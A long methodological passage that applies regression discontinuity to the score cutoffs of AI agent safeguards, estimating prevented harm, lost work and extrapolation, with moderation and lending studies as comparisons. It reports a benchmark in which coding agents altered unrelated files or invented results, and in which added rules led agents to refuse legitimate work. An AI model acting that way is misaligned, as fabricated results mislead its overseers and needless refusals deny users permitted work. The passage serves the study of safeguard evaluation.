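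If nearly all actions near the cutoff are benign, the analyst divides by about 0.05 instead of 0.85. Dividing by 0.05 multiplies both the jump in harm and its standard error by 20. For example, an invented estimate of −0.1 points with a standard error of 0.4 becomes −2 points with a standard error of 8, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −18 to +14. With an interval that wide, the analyst can't tell whether the block is very useful or very damaging.

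The estimate also multiplies small side effects of a flag by the same factor. Being flagged might lower harm by 0.1 points in the 95% of sessions where the action runs anyway, perhaps because the delay prompts the user to look at the screen. The estimated effect of a block would then be off by about 1.9 points.

*Nonparametric Regression Discontinuity Designs with Survival Outcomes* (2026) points out that the ratio does not exist when its denominator, the jump in treatment, is zero, and is unstable when the jump is close to zero. The usual confidence intervals also become unreliable. Cattaneo and colleagues recommend checking the jump in treatment first and proceeding only if its F-statistic is at least 20. For a single jump, the F-statistic is the square of the estimate divided by its standard error, so the jump has to be about 4.5 standard errors from zero. A jump of 0.05 passes if its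 standard error is no more than about 0.011. A busy safeguard may well collect enough data for that, since hardly any actions below the cutoff are blocked, but dividing by 0.05 still multiplies the numerator, and any error in it, by 20.

Anderson–Rubin tests avoid dividing by the jump in blocking. To test a proposed effect of −5 points, the analyst adds 5 points to the outcome of every blocked action, which cancels the proposed effect, and checks whether the adjusted outcome still jumps at the cutoff. The confidence set consists of every proposed effect that leaves no significant jump. The set remains valid when the cutoff barely changes blocking, but it is then often too wide to be useful. Cattaneo and colleagues advise reporting only the intention-to-treat effects when the jump in blocking is weak.

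Even a precise ratio would describe only the compliers, the flagged actions that are blocked, and these are an unusual group. By Anthropic's figures, the reasoning stage upholds about nine in ten flags on overeager actions and one in 20 on benign ones. If 3% of the actions at the cutoff were dangerous, roughly 7% of those flagged would be blocked, and more than a third of the blocked actions would be dangerous. An analyst could therefore find a large benefit per block even though 97% of the actions at the cutoff were harmless.

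An analyst can still estimate two quantities at a first-stage cutoff. The first is the intention-to-treat effect, which is how much harm referral to the reasoning stage prevents. An operator needs this to decide how many actions to refer. The second is the marginal harm rate, which the analyst can measure directly from the actions just below the cutoff because almost all of them run. Estimating the effect of a block on borderline actions would require a numerical score and a cutoff at the stage that makes the final decision.

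### Lost work

Blocks also stop useful work, and the analyst can measure this loss in the same way by changing the outcome. Let W equal 1 if the agent finishes the user's task and 0 otherwise. W is defined for sessions on both sides of the cutoff, and a block doesn't automatically make it zero. In the sharp version of the invented example, suppose agents finish 82% of tasks just below 0.80 and 79% just above. The block then lowers task completion by 3.0 percentage points. In the fuzzy version, the analyst divides this change by the same 0.85 and gets about −3.5 percentage points for compliers.

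This is far smaller than the share of harmless actions that the safeguard blocks. The marginal harm rate is 3.0%, so 97% of blocks at the cutoff stop actions that would have done no harm. In the example, most of those blocks have little effect because the agent finds another way to finish. Anthropic similarly says that a false positive in auto mode leads to "a single retry". An operator with a scored safeguard could check such a claim by looking for jumps at the cutoff in the number of later tool calls and in session time.

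Time matters most when the agent stops to ask the user, who might be away from the computer and not answer for hours. In the Codex snapshot, the agent stopped to ask after three of the seven denials. The analyst should therefore set a deadline, such as two hours after the scored action, and count the tasks finished by then. Without a deadline, a task finished after a long delay would count the same as one finished after a short delay.

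An analyst who wants to isolate benign work can safely restrict the sample only by things settled before the block, such as whether the user's request was legitimate. Dropping every session in which harm occurred would bias the comparison, because the block itself changes which sessions end in harm. The analyst would drop sessions just below the cutoff in which a dangerous action ran, but keep sessions just above it in which the safeguard stopped an equally dangerous action.

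In the sharp example, 1,000 blocks at the cutoff prevent 21 harms and leave 30 tasks unfinished, so the blocks are worthwhile if the average harm is worse than about 1.4 unfinished tasks. That is clearly true of a deleted production database but probably not of a stray file in the wrong folder. An analyst who has graded the severity of each harm can use that grade as the outcome instead of whether a harm occurred.

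## Studies that have used a classifier's cutoff this way

Researchers have applied regression discontinuity to moderation systems on Facebook, Wikipedia and X, which delete, flag or publish an item when its score reaches a cutoff. The Facebook and Wikipedia data date from 2019 to 2022, and all of the studies concern people writing online, not agents operating software. They still show which outcomes researchers could measure at a real cutoff and how they could misread the records.

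### What people did after a deletion

The largest study, whose conference version is Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023), covers 412 million public Facebook comments that adults in the United States wrote in English between June and August 2022. A classifier scored each comment from 0 to 1 on how likely it was to break Facebook's rules on violence and incitement. At one cutoff, Facebook hid the comment, so readers saw it only if they changed a setting to show all comments. At a higher cutoff, it deleted the comment and sent the writer a warning. Writers with a recent violation also could not post for 24 hours.

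Horta Ribeiro and colleagues took each user's first comment that scored within 0.05 of a cutoff and followed the user for 7, 14, 21 or 28 days. They did the same for each thread, meaning all the comments under one post. Each user or thread therefore enters an analysis once, and later comments, which the first decision may have influenced, count only as outcomes. The outcomes were the number of comments and the number of "interventions", which are later comments that Facebook hid or deleted. Because the design is fuzzy, they divided the jump in each outcome by the jump in deletions.

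| Followed after the first comment near the deletion cutoff | Outcome | Average just below the cutoff | Effect of deletion | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-time offenders, 7 days | Interventions | 0.23 | −0.117 | −0.151 to −0.084 |
| First-time offenders, 7 days | Comments and posts | 13 | −4.55 | −6.00 to −3.11 |
| Threads with 20 or fewer earlier comments | Interventions | 1.5 | −0.946 | −1.59 to −0.30 |
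| Threads with 20 or fewer earlier comments | Comments | 27.7 | −13.16 | −21.23 to −5.10 |

Deletion roughly halved the interventions against first-time offenders over the following week. Much of that drop came from people writing about a third fewer comments and posts. If the share that broke the rules had stayed the same, writing less would have reduced interventions by about 0.08, compared with the full drop of 0.117. The remainder suggests that people also broke the rules less often per comment. This split is rough because the averages cover everyone just below the cutoff, while the effects cover only compliers, the people whose comment Facebook deleted because it reached the cutoff.

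Over 28 days, deletion reduced interventions by 0.192 and comments by 2.0. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that it deterred rule-breaking for longer than it deterred commenting. The evidence that commenting recovered is weak, because the interval for comments runs from −10.1 to +6.1 and easily includes the whole first-week reduction. The claim of a lasting effect on rule-breaking also needs care, because the counts are cumulative and about 60% of the 28-day reduction in interventions had happened by day 7, although the 28-day estimate uses fewer users. Repeat offenders showed a similar pattern once their suspension ended, with 0.107 fewer interventions over 7 days and 0.277 fewer over 28.

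In short threads, deletion prevented about one later intervention. The reduction was still 0.876 without the original writer's own comments, so nearly all of it came from other people, probably because they could not react to a comment they never saw. The estimates for longer threads are too imprecise to be useful.

These results correspond to λ₁ − λ₀, the change in later harm after a block. The change was a reduction on Facebook and an increase in the invented agent example. The Facebook result gives little reason to expect a reduction for agents. A person can remember a warning for weeks, but an agent that starts each session without memory of earlier ones can't, and within the session it still has the user's task to finish.

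Hiding a comment had no measurable effect on later behaviour. For first-time offenders, the estimated change in interventions over 7 days was +0.007, with an interval from −0.011 to +0.026. The sample of 723,278 users was large enough to rule out a reduction even a tenth as big as the one from deletion. Hiding could still be worthwhile because fewer people see a hidden comment, which neither outcome measures. Its effect might also be larger for comments worse than those at the hiding cutoff.

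Because Facebook normally hid comments that scored just below the deletion cutoff, the study compares deletion with hiding, not with leaving the comment up. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues caution that the full effect of deletion may be larger. The estimate also combines the effects of removing the comment and warning its writer. An agent safeguard with several cutoffs would raise the same comparison problem. If it asked the user for approval at scores of 0.60 or higher and blocked the action at 0.80 or higher, the jump at 0.80 would measure the effect of blocking compared with asking.

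### Checks on the Facebook estimates

The researchers first checked whether users had pushed their comments to one side of a cutoff. They used a density test to check for a jump in the number of comments at the cutoff, and the p-value was above 0.05. They had not expected manipulation, since users would have needed to know a comment's score before posting it.

Their placebo tests, which repeated every analysis with outcomes from before the comment, are more informative. The UK payday loan study used the same check. None of the 48 placebo estimates was statistically significant, although one or two could easily have been by chance. For first-time offenders, the placebo estimate for interventions over 7 days was +0.013 (interval −0.008 to +0.035), so an existing difference in behaviour can't explain a drop of 0.117.

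Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also varied the bandwidth slightly in four of the analyses, and the results held. None of these checks addresses the study's use of Facebook's own enforcement to measure rule-breaking. Interventions fall when people break fewer rules, but also when they break rules in ways Facebook's systems miss. An agent study would have the same weakness if it used later blocks as its measure of later harm.

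### Flags that influence a human reviewer

On Wikipedia, a machine-learning service called ORES estimates the probability that an edit is damaging. A tool called RCFilters then places a coloured marker beside high-scoring edits in the list of recent changes, and volunteers decide whether to undo them. The marker works like a safeguard's cutoff that only sends an action to a second check.

In *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021) analysed these flags in 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020. RCFilters had separate cutoffs for edits that were "maybe", "likely" and "very likely" damaging, and the cutoffs differed between editions. The researchers used edits within 0.03 of a cutoff and excluded edits by bots. They counted an edit as reverted if someone other than its author undid it within 48 hours.

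Flags changed volunteers' decisions a great deal. On English Wikipedia, the estimated share of edits that volunteers reverted rose from about 6% just below the "maybe damaging" cutoff to 17% just above it. It rose from 25% to 47% at the "likely damaging" cutoff and from 73% to 80% at the "very likely damaging" cutoff. The last estimate is the least reliable because bots on some editions automatically revert edits above the same cutoff, so the jump may combine the effects of the flag and the bots.

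The effect also depended on who made the edit. Wikipedia lets people edit without an account, and volunteers tend to be more suspicious of these unregistered editors.

| Flag | Editors | Reverted just below the cutoff | Reverted just above | Jump (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | Unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% | 5.7 |
| Maybe damaging | Registered | 4.6% | 14.3% | 9.7 |
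| Likely damaging | Unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% | 16.7 |
| Likely damaging | Registered | 15.5% | 44.5% | 29.0 |

Without a flag, volunteers were far more likely to revert unregistered editors than registered ones. At the "likely damaging" cutoff, this gap shrank from 18 percentage points just below to about 6 just above. TeBlunthuis and colleagues take this as evidence that flags can make moderation fairer by drawing attention to bad edits from people whom volunteers usually trust. But at the "maybe damaging" cutoff, the flag widened the gap between registered editors with and without a profile page. It raised the revert rate from 4.0% to 7.4% for those with a page, and from 5.6% to 18.1% for those without one, who are often newcomers.

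A higher revert rate could mean that volunteers caught more damage or that they undid more good edits. To tell which, the researchers measured the share of reverts that a third person reversed. For edits by unregistered editors, this share fell from 3.08% to 2.81% at the "likely damaging" cutoff, which suggests slightly better decisions. However, the calculation includes only reverted edits, and the flag changes which edits volunteers revert, so the edits on the two sides of the cutoff may not be comparable. The same problem would arise with agent sessions if an analyst dropped every session in which harm occurred.

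The Wikipedia results suggest that relying on human review can bias measurements of harm. Volunteers undid flagged edits just above the "maybe damaging" cutoff three times as often as unflagged edits just below it, although the two groups should be about equally damaging. If an operator relies on staff to notice harm in agent sessions, and staff look harder at sessions with a block, recorded harm would be higher just above the cutoff even if the true rate were the same on both sides. Blocking would then look less effective than it is. Automatic records, such as a count of deleted database rows, would avoid this bias.

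### Differences between communities

Wang and Zhu (2022), in *How are ML-Based Online Content Moderation Systems Actually Used?*, studied the same flags in 17 language editions to find out whether communities responded differently. They used 4 million edits from 2019 and 2020, again within 0.03 of a cutoff.

In small editions, with fewer than 100,000 new edits a month, the lowest flag multiplied the odds of a revert by about 3.5. Because reverts are rare there, this is an increase of only about 2.4 percentage points. The same flag had almost no effect in medium and large editions. The highest flag increased reverts by about 3.6 percentage points in large editions and had no detectable effect in small ones. Wang and Zhu suggest that volunteers in large communities concentrate on removing the worst edits quickly, while those in small communities try to catch anything that might be harmful.

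The effect of a flag also varied with how many editors were active on an article. The lowest flag raised the revert rate by about half a point on articles with few active editors and had no clear effect on busier ones, where people were probably already watching. The highest flag raised it by 4.1 points on the quietest articles and 2.3 points on the rest.

The effects of an agent safeguard could vary in a similar way if users or reviewers respond to its decisions. A block might have different effects at a company where engineers watch every session than at one where agents run overnight, even if both use the same classifier and cutoff. An estimate that pools the two companies could be wrong for both.

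The two Wikipedia studies also report different overall effects. TeBlunthuis and colleagues estimate that the lowest flag multiplied the odds of a revert by 3.4, while Wang and Zhu estimate 1.02. For the highest flag, the estimates are 1.5 and 1.2. Community size is unlikely to explain the difference. Large editions supplied about 70% of Wang and Zhu's edits near the lowest cutoff, and TeBlunthuis and colleagues weighted each edition by its number of edits, so large editions count heavily in both studies. Wang and Zhu discuss why their findings on fairness differ from the earlier study's, but not why their overall effect is so much smaller.

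One possible explanation is the quality of the records. Wikipedia changed its cutoffs over time. TeBlunthuis and colleagues used server logs to work out which cutoff applied to each edit, and they used the scores ORES gave at the time. Wang and Zhu describe cutoffs that vary by edition but do not mention tracking changes over time. If some of their cutoffs were out of date, their analysis would have put some flagged and unflagged edits on the same side, which would shrink the estimated jump.

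That explanation is a guess, but Wang and Zhu's check doesn't rule it out. They tested whether features such as an edit's length and number of external links jumped at the cutoff, and found no detectable differences. They would probably have found the same with a misplaced cutoff, because nothing is likely to change at a score Wikipedia wasn't using. An operator can avoid this problem by logging the cutoff in force with every action.

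### Scores that change after the decision

On X, users can write corrections, called Community Notes, to misleading posts. X publishes a note if its helpfulness score reaches 0.4. An algorithm calculates the score from other users' ratings and requires support from people who usually disagree with each other. Here a high score is good, and the treatment is publication.

Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025), in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, asked whether people are more likely to write a second note if X publishes their first. The 2026 revision uses data up to June 2026 and covers 134,525 first notes since January 2024.

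A note's score changes as ratings arrive. Reconstructing each note's score over time would have required far more computing power than the researchers had, so they used final scores. Some notes that X had once published ended below the 0.4 cutoff, which makes the design fuzzy. X had at some point published fewer than half of the notes with final scores between 0.35 and 0.38, but more than 90% of those between 0.40 and 0.42.

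Notes scoring between 0.39 and 0.40 did not fit this pattern, because X had published 78% of them at some point. The researchers traced this to a rule that lets a published note stay published if its score slips to 0.39. The number of notes in that range was also unusual. The researchers therefore used a donut design, dropping every note within 0.01 of the cutoff and estimating the jump from notes a little further away.

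Publication raised the estimated chance of writing a second note by 9.6 percentage points, from a baseline of about 69%. The 95% confidence interval runs from −3.3 to +23.5, so the data are compatible with no effect and with a large one. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues also ran a simpler version of the analysis at false cutoffs of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.45, where nothing should change. The estimated jumps were −2.0, −1.9 and +3.2 points, compared with +5.0 at the real cutoff. None was statistically significant, but the jump at 0.45 was not much smaller than the one at the real cutoff.

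Publication shows a note to many more people, which may bring in new ratings that move its score. The final score would then be partly a result of publication, and notes that ended on either side of 0.4 could differ for that reason. Dropping the notes nearest the cutoff does not solve this more basic problem. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues say the obvious improvement would be to use the score at the time of the decision. This is easier with agent safeguards because they score an action before it runs. The operator only has to save that score and not replace it later, for example by running a newer classifier over old logs.

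### The harm a removed item would have done

None of these studies estimated the harm that the moderated item itself would have caused, so none provides an equivalent of the marginal harm rate. The Facebook study counted later comments and interventions but did not measure whether a threatening comment frightened someone or led to violence. Hidden comments just below the deletion cutoff were still visible to some readers and might have revealed part of that harm, but the researchers did not measure it. On Wikipedia, a revert records a volunteer's opinion of an edit, not how many readers the edit misled. The Community Notes study measured only whether authors kept writing.

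An agent study could measure more of the consequences, because an agent's actions often leave traces in the systems it uses. A deleted table or a broken deployment is easier to record than a comment's effect on its readers. However, no regression discontinuity study of an AI agent safeguard appears to have been published as of October 2026. A tutorial on the programming site freeCodeCamp applies the method to a related decision, in which a confidence cutoff of 0.85 determines whether a query goes to a premium language model. Its 50,000 users are synthetic, so it provides no evidence about a real system.

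Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that people usually judge moderation classifiers by precision, the share of flagged items that break the rules, and recall, the share of rule-breaking items that the classifier flags. Tests of agent safeguards also tend to focus on whether the verdict is correct. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the safeguard receives the user's instruction, the current screen and a proposed action. It classifies the action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe, and the benchmark compares that verdict with a label.

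The same safeguard can also run during a live task. When it blocks an action, it returns a short explanation and the agent proposes a different action. A researcher could measure the outcomes of those tasks, but the safeguard outputs one of three categories rather than a score, so there is no cutoff to study.

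## Why the estimate holds only near the cutoff

In the invented example, the marginal harm rate is 3%, meaning that 3% of the actions at the cutoff would do harm if the safeguard allowed them. Most operators would rather know how much harm all their blocks prevented. That depends on the average harm rate, which is the share of all blocked actions that would have caused harm if allowed. The average rate can be far above or below the marginal rate.

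Let m(s) be the share of actions with score s that would do harm if allowed. The allowed actions show m(s) at every score below 0.80, and the continuity assumption extends the curve to 0.80. The log contains no allowed actions above 0.80, and continuity at 0.80 does not determine m(s) at higher scores. Any claim about m(0.85) or m(0.95) therefore needs a further assumption about the shape of the curve.

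Suppose the safeguard blocked 10,000 actions, spread evenly over scores from 0.80 to 1.00. The number of harms it prevented depends on how the harm rate changes as scores rise above the cutoff.

| Harm rate above the cutoff | Average harm rate of blocked actions | Harms prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 3% | 3% | 300 |
| Rises in a straight line to 40% at 1.00 | 21.5% | 2,150 |
| Falls in a straight line to 1% at 1.00 | 2% | 200 |

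The estimate at the cutoff is 3% in every row, so it can't be used to distinguish between the rows. The totals also include only harm from the blocked actions, not harm from whatever the agents did instead.

The harm rate might not rise with the score, even though a higher score is supposed to mean more danger. A classifier might give its highest scores to commands that only look alarming, such as bulk deletions that agents mostly aim at temporary folders. An operator who assumes that the harm rate never falls as the score rises can conclude that the blocks prevented at least 300 harms, but this assumption sets no useful upper limit.

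In 1963, Campbell, one of the method's inventors, and his co-author Stanley warned that the effect has been demonstrated only for people at the cutoff score, and that the number of "plausible rival hypotheses" grows the further one extrapolates. *Wanna Get Away?* (Angrist and Rokkanen, 2012) quotes their warning.

### Average and marginal borrowers at a UK lender

One lender's records show how different the two answers can be. In *High-Cost Debt and Borrower Reputation*, Liberman, Paravisini and Pathania (2016) studied 51,355 first-time applicants to a chain of shops in England that lent an average of £288 at annual rates above 700%. They could measure the effect of such a loan on a borrower's credit score in two ways.

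The first used the fact that some of the shops' loan officers approved more people than others. Among applicants of the same nationality at the same branch, the officer was assigned by chance. Being assigned to an officer one standard deviation more lenient raised the chance of taking a loan by 2.2 percentage points, from an average of 67%. Liberman and colleagues compared the later credit scores of applicants assigned to lenient and strict officers, and scaled up the difference to get the effect of a loan. Taking a loan lowered the credit score by 4.7% within the same quarter and by about 10% a year later.

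The other comparison was a fuzzy regression discontinuity at a credit score of 400, the lender's usual minimum. Scoring above 400 raised the chance of taking a loan by about 25 percentage points. For these applicants, the loan had no detectable effect on credit scores, either immediately or over the next four quarters. The estimated effect after a year was a fall of about 1%, with a 99% confidence interval that excludes the 10% fall from the loan officer comparison.

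Liberman and colleagues explain the gap by what a high-cost loan signals to other lenders. The average applicant had a credit score of 539, so the loan could still damage their reputation. Lenders already saw someone with a score near 400 as a bad risk, so they learned nothing new from one more expensive loan. This is plausible, but people with different credit scores also differ in many other ways, as the researchers acknowledge.

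Calling the loan officer result an "average" also slightly overstates its scope. Strictly, it describes applicants whose loan depended on which officer handled their application, and leaves out those whom every officer would have approved or rejected. The researchers' defence is that in every group they checked, including applicants with high and low credit scores, lenient officers approved more people.

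The working paper reported that average borrowers also defaulted more a year later, while marginal ones did not. The published version, *High-cost debt and perceived creditworthiness* (2021), reports no effect on later repayment. It still finds that the loans lowered credit scores and reduced later bank credit, but not for borrowers whom lenders already considered high risk.

A regulator with only the cutoff study would have concluded that these loans do not affect a borrower's credit score, which is wrong for the typical customer. Results at one cutoff may not hold at others either. Gathergood and colleagues found that loans from eleven UK payday lenders did lead to more missed payments among marginal applicants. At the Mexican bank, the effect of approval on existing cards changed sign between scores of 670 and 700.

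### Deciding whether to move the cutoff

An estimate at the cutoff is enough to judge a small change in the cutoff, because the change affects only actions that score nearby. If the operator raises the cutoff from 0.80 to 0.81, 500 of the 10,000 blocked actions will run. About 15 of them would do harm if the harm rate is flat or falling, and about 20 if it is climbing towards 40%. The scenarios differ more than tenfold over all the blocked actions, but by only about 5 harms for this change. With a cutoff of 0.85, the number of extra harms would range from 69 to 191.

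Whether the operator should release those 500 actions depends on what mistakes cost. Let blocking one harmless action cost 1 and let one harm cost R. Blocking actions with score s pays if

R · m(s) > 1 − m(s), or equivalently m(s) > 1/(R + 1)

If a harm is 50 times as bad as losing a benign action, blocking is worthwhile when the harm rate is above 1/51, or about 2%. At the cutoff, the harm rate is 3%, so each block prevents expected harm equivalent to 50 × 0.03 = 1.5 lost benign actions and stops an average of 0.97 benign actions. Blocking therefore looks clearly worthwhile there.

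But once we count what agents do afterwards, a block in the example reduces the rate of harm by only 2.1 percentage points. The gain from blocking falls to 50 × 0.021 = 1.05, while the loss stays at 0.97, so blocking is close to break-even. If a harm were 40 times as bad as a lost benign action, blocking would be worthwhile based on the gross rate (1.2 against 0.97) but not on the net effect (0.84 against 0.97).

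The ratio of 50 is invented, and a real one could be much higher. If blocking a harmless action usually leads to one retry, deleting a production database might be as bad as many thousands of retries. At a ratio of 1,000, blocking is worthwhile on the gross rate once one action in 1,001 would do harm.

The information missing from the log depends on whether the operator wants to lower the cutoff or raise it. Below 0.80, the operator can measure the harm rate directly from actions that ran. If the rate is still above 2% at 0.75, the operator should block there as well under the gross rule. But the log doesn't show how agents would respond to a block at 0.75, because no actions have been blocked there. Above 0.80, the log shows how much harm follows a block at every score up to 1.00, but not how much harm the blocked actions would have done. The cutoff is the only score at which the operator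 can compare the harm from actions that run with the harm that follows a block.

### Extrapolating from the slope

To go slightly further, the analyst can use the slopes of the fitted lines as well as their heights. Dong and Lewbel (2015), in *Identifying the Effect of Changing the Policy Threshold in Regression Discontinuity Models*, show that the slope just above the cutoff minus the slope just below it measures how fast the effect changes with the score. Write τ(c) for the effect at the cutoff and τ′(c) for that difference in slopes. The effect at a nearby score s is then approximately

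τ(s) ≈ τ(c) + (s − c) · τ′(c)

This requires the average potential outcomes to have neither a jump nor a kink at the cutoff. The assumption is stronger than continuity, but analysts who fit local straight lines usually make it.

Dong and Lewbel applied the formula to the Adams Scholarship, which waives tuition at public colleges in Massachusetts for students above a test-score cutoff. At the cutoff, the scholarship raised the share of students choosing a four-year public college by about 8 percentage points. The effect shrank by 1.9 percentage points for each extra grade point on the test, probably because stronger students had better private colleges to choose from. The formula predicts that if the state lowered the cutoff by two grade points, the effect would be about 12 percentage points for students at the new cutoff.

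For harm from the scored action itself, only the slope below the cutoff matters. Suppose the harm rate rises by 0.1 percentage points per 0.01 of score just below the cutoff of 0.80. The predicted rate is then 3.1% at 0.81 and 5% at 1.00, and the predicted total for all 10,000 blocked actions is 400 harms. The prediction for 0.81 is reasonable, but the one for 1.00 is little better than a guess. For any fixed limit on how sharply the curve can bend, the largest possible error grows with the square of the distance from the cutoff, so it is 400 times as large at 1.00 as at 0.81. A harm rate that climbed gently to 0.95 and then rose steeply to 40% would produce the same data below the cutoff.

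Angrist and Rokkanen ran into this difficulty when they estimated how attending Boston's selective public schools, known as exam schools, affected the maths results of students who scored well away from the admission cutoff. When they extended fitted curves past the cutoff, the estimated effect of the most selective school on students 15 percentiles above its cutoff changed sign between a second-degree and a third-degree polynomial. The slope method's estimates were steadier for that school, but for the least selective one they still depended on the degree of the polynomial. They were also less precise throughout.

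Predicting what happens when the cutoff moves requires one more assumption, which Dong and Lewbel call local policy invariance. The effect at a given score must not change just because the cutoff moves slightly. In their example, the National Merit certificate might lose prestige if a lower cutoff produced more winners. An agent safeguard could violate the assumption if it stops a session after a fixed number of denials. A lower cutoff would leave more sessions close to that limit when an action scored 0.85, so blocking the action would more often end the session.

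### Comparing similar actions on both sides

Angrist and Rokkanen turned to a method that does not rely on the shape of the curve. Exam schools rank applicants on an admission test and their school grades, so the score predicts later results mainly because it reflects past achievement. The researchers had other measures of past achievement, from state tests taken in earlier years. They assumed that among students with the same earlier results and background, the admission score says nothing more about how a student would do. In symbols, with x for the background information,

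E[Y(j) | S, x] = E[Y(j) | x] for j = 0 and 1

Under this assumption, an analyst can use rejected students with the same x to estimate how a high-scoring student would have done without an exam school.

The assumption is partly testable, because on each side of the cutoff the score should no longer predict the outcome once the analyst controls for x. This largely held for ninth-grade applicants. For students well above the cutoff of the most selective school, attendance made little difference to maths or English results. At the least selective school, the estimated gains in English were nearly a fifth of a standard deviation and extended to applicants well below the cutoff.

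For a safeguard, x might include the tool, the target system, whether the action is reversible and whether the user asked for it. Suppose 5,000 blocked actions scored between 0.80 and 0.90, and 3,500 were on test systems and 1,500 on production systems. If similar allowed actions caused harm 2% of the time on test systems and 8% of the time on production systems, the blocked actions would have caused 70 + 120 = 190 harms, an average rate of 3.8%.

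Choosing x is difficult. If x includes everything the classifier saw, it nearly determines the score, and no allowed action will match a blocked one. If x is too coarse, the score will still carry information about danger that x misses, and the blocked production commands will be more dangerous than the allowed ones. The method works best when much of the variation in the score is irrelevant to harm, for example when the classifier reacts to the wording of a command, so the assumption is harder to satisfy when the score predicts harm well.

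The analyst can check whether harm still rises with the score among allowed actions with the same x. If it does, the assumption is wrong, but finding no rise would support the assumption only for scores below 0.80. Some blocked actions will also have no allowed match in the log. For example, a command that sends passwords to an unknown server may never score below 0.80. Angrist and Rokkanen suggest a weaker version of the assumption that applies only within a set distance of the cutoff, and this is probably the most a safeguard's operator could defend.

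### Using several cutoffs

A safeguard with different cutoffs for different customers provides some of the missing data. If the cutoff is 0.80 for one group and 0.90 for another, the safeguard blocks actions scoring 0.85 for the first group and lets them run for the second.

*Extrapolating Treatment Effects in Multi-Cutoff Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo, Keele and colleagues, 2018) develops this idea with data on a Colombian student loan programme. The programme ranked students by exam result from 1, the best, to 1,000. Until 2008, students nationwide needed position 850 or better. From 2009 the cutoff varied by region and year, and the study used students who faced a cutoff of either 850 or 571. A student in position 700 qualified under the easier cutoff but not the harder one. Treating the two cutoffs as one gives an average effect on college enrolment of 12.5 percentage points,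 with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 21.9, but this estimate applies only to students close to one of the cutoffs.

To estimate the loan's effect on the students in between, Cattaneo and colleagues measured the difference in enrolment between the two groups at positions where neither qualified. They assumed that this difference would have been the same at better positions if nobody had received a loan. Economists who compare two regions before and after a new law similarly assume that both would otherwise have followed parallel trends.

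In the safeguard example, let m₁ be the harm rate for customers with the 0.80 cutoff and m₂ the rate for those with the 0.90 cutoff. For scores between 0.80 and 0.90,

m₁(s) = m₂(s) + [m₁(0.80) − m₂(0.80)]

If 3.0% of the first group's actions and 2.0% of the second group's do harm at a score of 0.80, the gap is one percentage point. If 4.5% of the second group's actions do harm at 0.85, the estimate for the first group is 5.5%, assuming the gap stays constant. If the first group's actions were always 1.5 times as risky instead, its rate at 0.85 would be 6.75%. The analyst can compare the groups at scores below 0.80, where actions run for both, to see which pattern fits better.

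Customers may choose a high cutoff because their high-scoring actions are harmless, perhaps because their agents work only on disposable test machines. The gap between the groups would then widen as the score rises, and the estimate for the first group would be too low. Assigning cutoffs for reasons unrelated to risk would make the comparison more convincing. Even then, it would give no information about actions that score above 0.90, the highest cutoff in use.

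To estimate the effect farther from the cutoff, the operator needs to have applied the same block at different scores for different groups or periods. The two cutoffs in the Facebook study don't meet this requirement because they triggered different treatments and applied to everyone.

An update that changes the cutoff can provide evidence about actions with scores further from it. If an operator lowers the cutoff from 0.90 to 0.80, the older log shows what actions scoring 0.85 did when they ran. The comparison assumes that users and tasks did not change in the meantime. If the update also replaced the classifier, a score of 0.85 may no longer mean the same thing, and the operator would have to rescore the old actions with the new classifier. Records from before the safeguard existed could be even more useful, since actions at every score ran then. Cattaneo and colleagues mention similar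 methods that use outcomes from before a rule began.

Actions above the cutoff that ran because a user overrode the block are weaker evidence, since they may be safer or more dangerous than the actions that stayed blocked.

### Paired test runs

A researcher can run the same test tasks with and without a safeguard instead of extrapolating from real sessions. Dai and Wang (2026) did this in *AGENTGUARD* with 15 behavioural rules learned from past failures of coding agents. Claude Code, running on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted each of 100 programming tasks three times with the rules and three times without them, for a total of 600 runs. Every run started from a fresh copy of the same code repository.

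With the rules, the share of runs with abnormal behaviour, such as changing unrelated files or inventing results, fell from 69.0% to 26.7%. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 33.0 to 51.7 percentage points. In 41 tasks the agent behaved abnormally only without the rules, and in 3 tasks only with them. The rules also made the agent too cautious, and it refused or abandoned legitimate work in 19.3% of runs, compared with none without them. Even so, the share of runs that did everything correctly rose from 21.7% to 35.0%.

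These are average effects over whole tasks, so they include dangerous actions that would score far above any cutoff. Estimating them requires no continuity assumption or extrapolation along a score. However, AgentGuard only adds instructions, without intercepting or blocking anything, so its results are weak evidence of what a blocking safeguard would achieve. The three reviewers could also see which runs had the rules, which may have influenced their verdicts.

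The choice of tasks is a larger problem, because each one contained a step that its designers had added to provoke bad behaviour. If only one real task in 50 contained such a step, and the rules made no difference to the others, the reduction of 42.3 points would shrink to about 0.8 points.

The operator of a scored safeguard could combine the two approaches. In a sandbox, the operator would record each action's score but let every action run, which would show harm rates at scores up to 1.00. The operator could then check the sandbox results against the real log. If about 3% of sandbox actions scoring just below 0.80 cause harm, as in real sessions, the sandbox rates at higher scores become more believable. If 15% do, the test tasks are too unlike real work to be used to estimate harm rates above the cutoff.

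## How much data the estimate needs

In the invented example, the harm rate of 3% is about one percentage point above the break-even rate of 2%, so it supports blocking at the cutoff only if its margin of error is about one point or less.

### The sample size

Suppose first that the harm rate p were the same at every score near the cutoff, so that the analyst could simply average. With n independent actions, the 95% margin of error is e = 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n). Solving for n gives

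n = 1.96² · p(1 − p)/e²

For a rate of 3% and a margin of one point, n is about 1,100.

The harm rate usually changes with the score, however, so the analyst fits a line and takes its height at the cutoff. The cutoff lies at the very edge of the data, where a small error in the slope moves the line most. For an ordinary least-squares line, the variance of the height at a distance d from the average score is

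(σ²/n) · (1 + d²/v)

where σ² is the variance of the outcome, here p(1 − p), and v is the variance of the scores. If the scores are spread evenly over a window of width h, the cutoff is h/2 from the average score, and v is h²/12. Then d²/v = (h²/4)/(h²/12) = 3, so the variance is 4σ²/n. The line therefore needs four times as many actions as the average, or about 4,500. With triangular weights, the factor is 4.8.

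| Quantity to estimate | Actions for a simple average | Actions for a line fitted to the cutoff | Checked actions, if 0.05% fall in the window |
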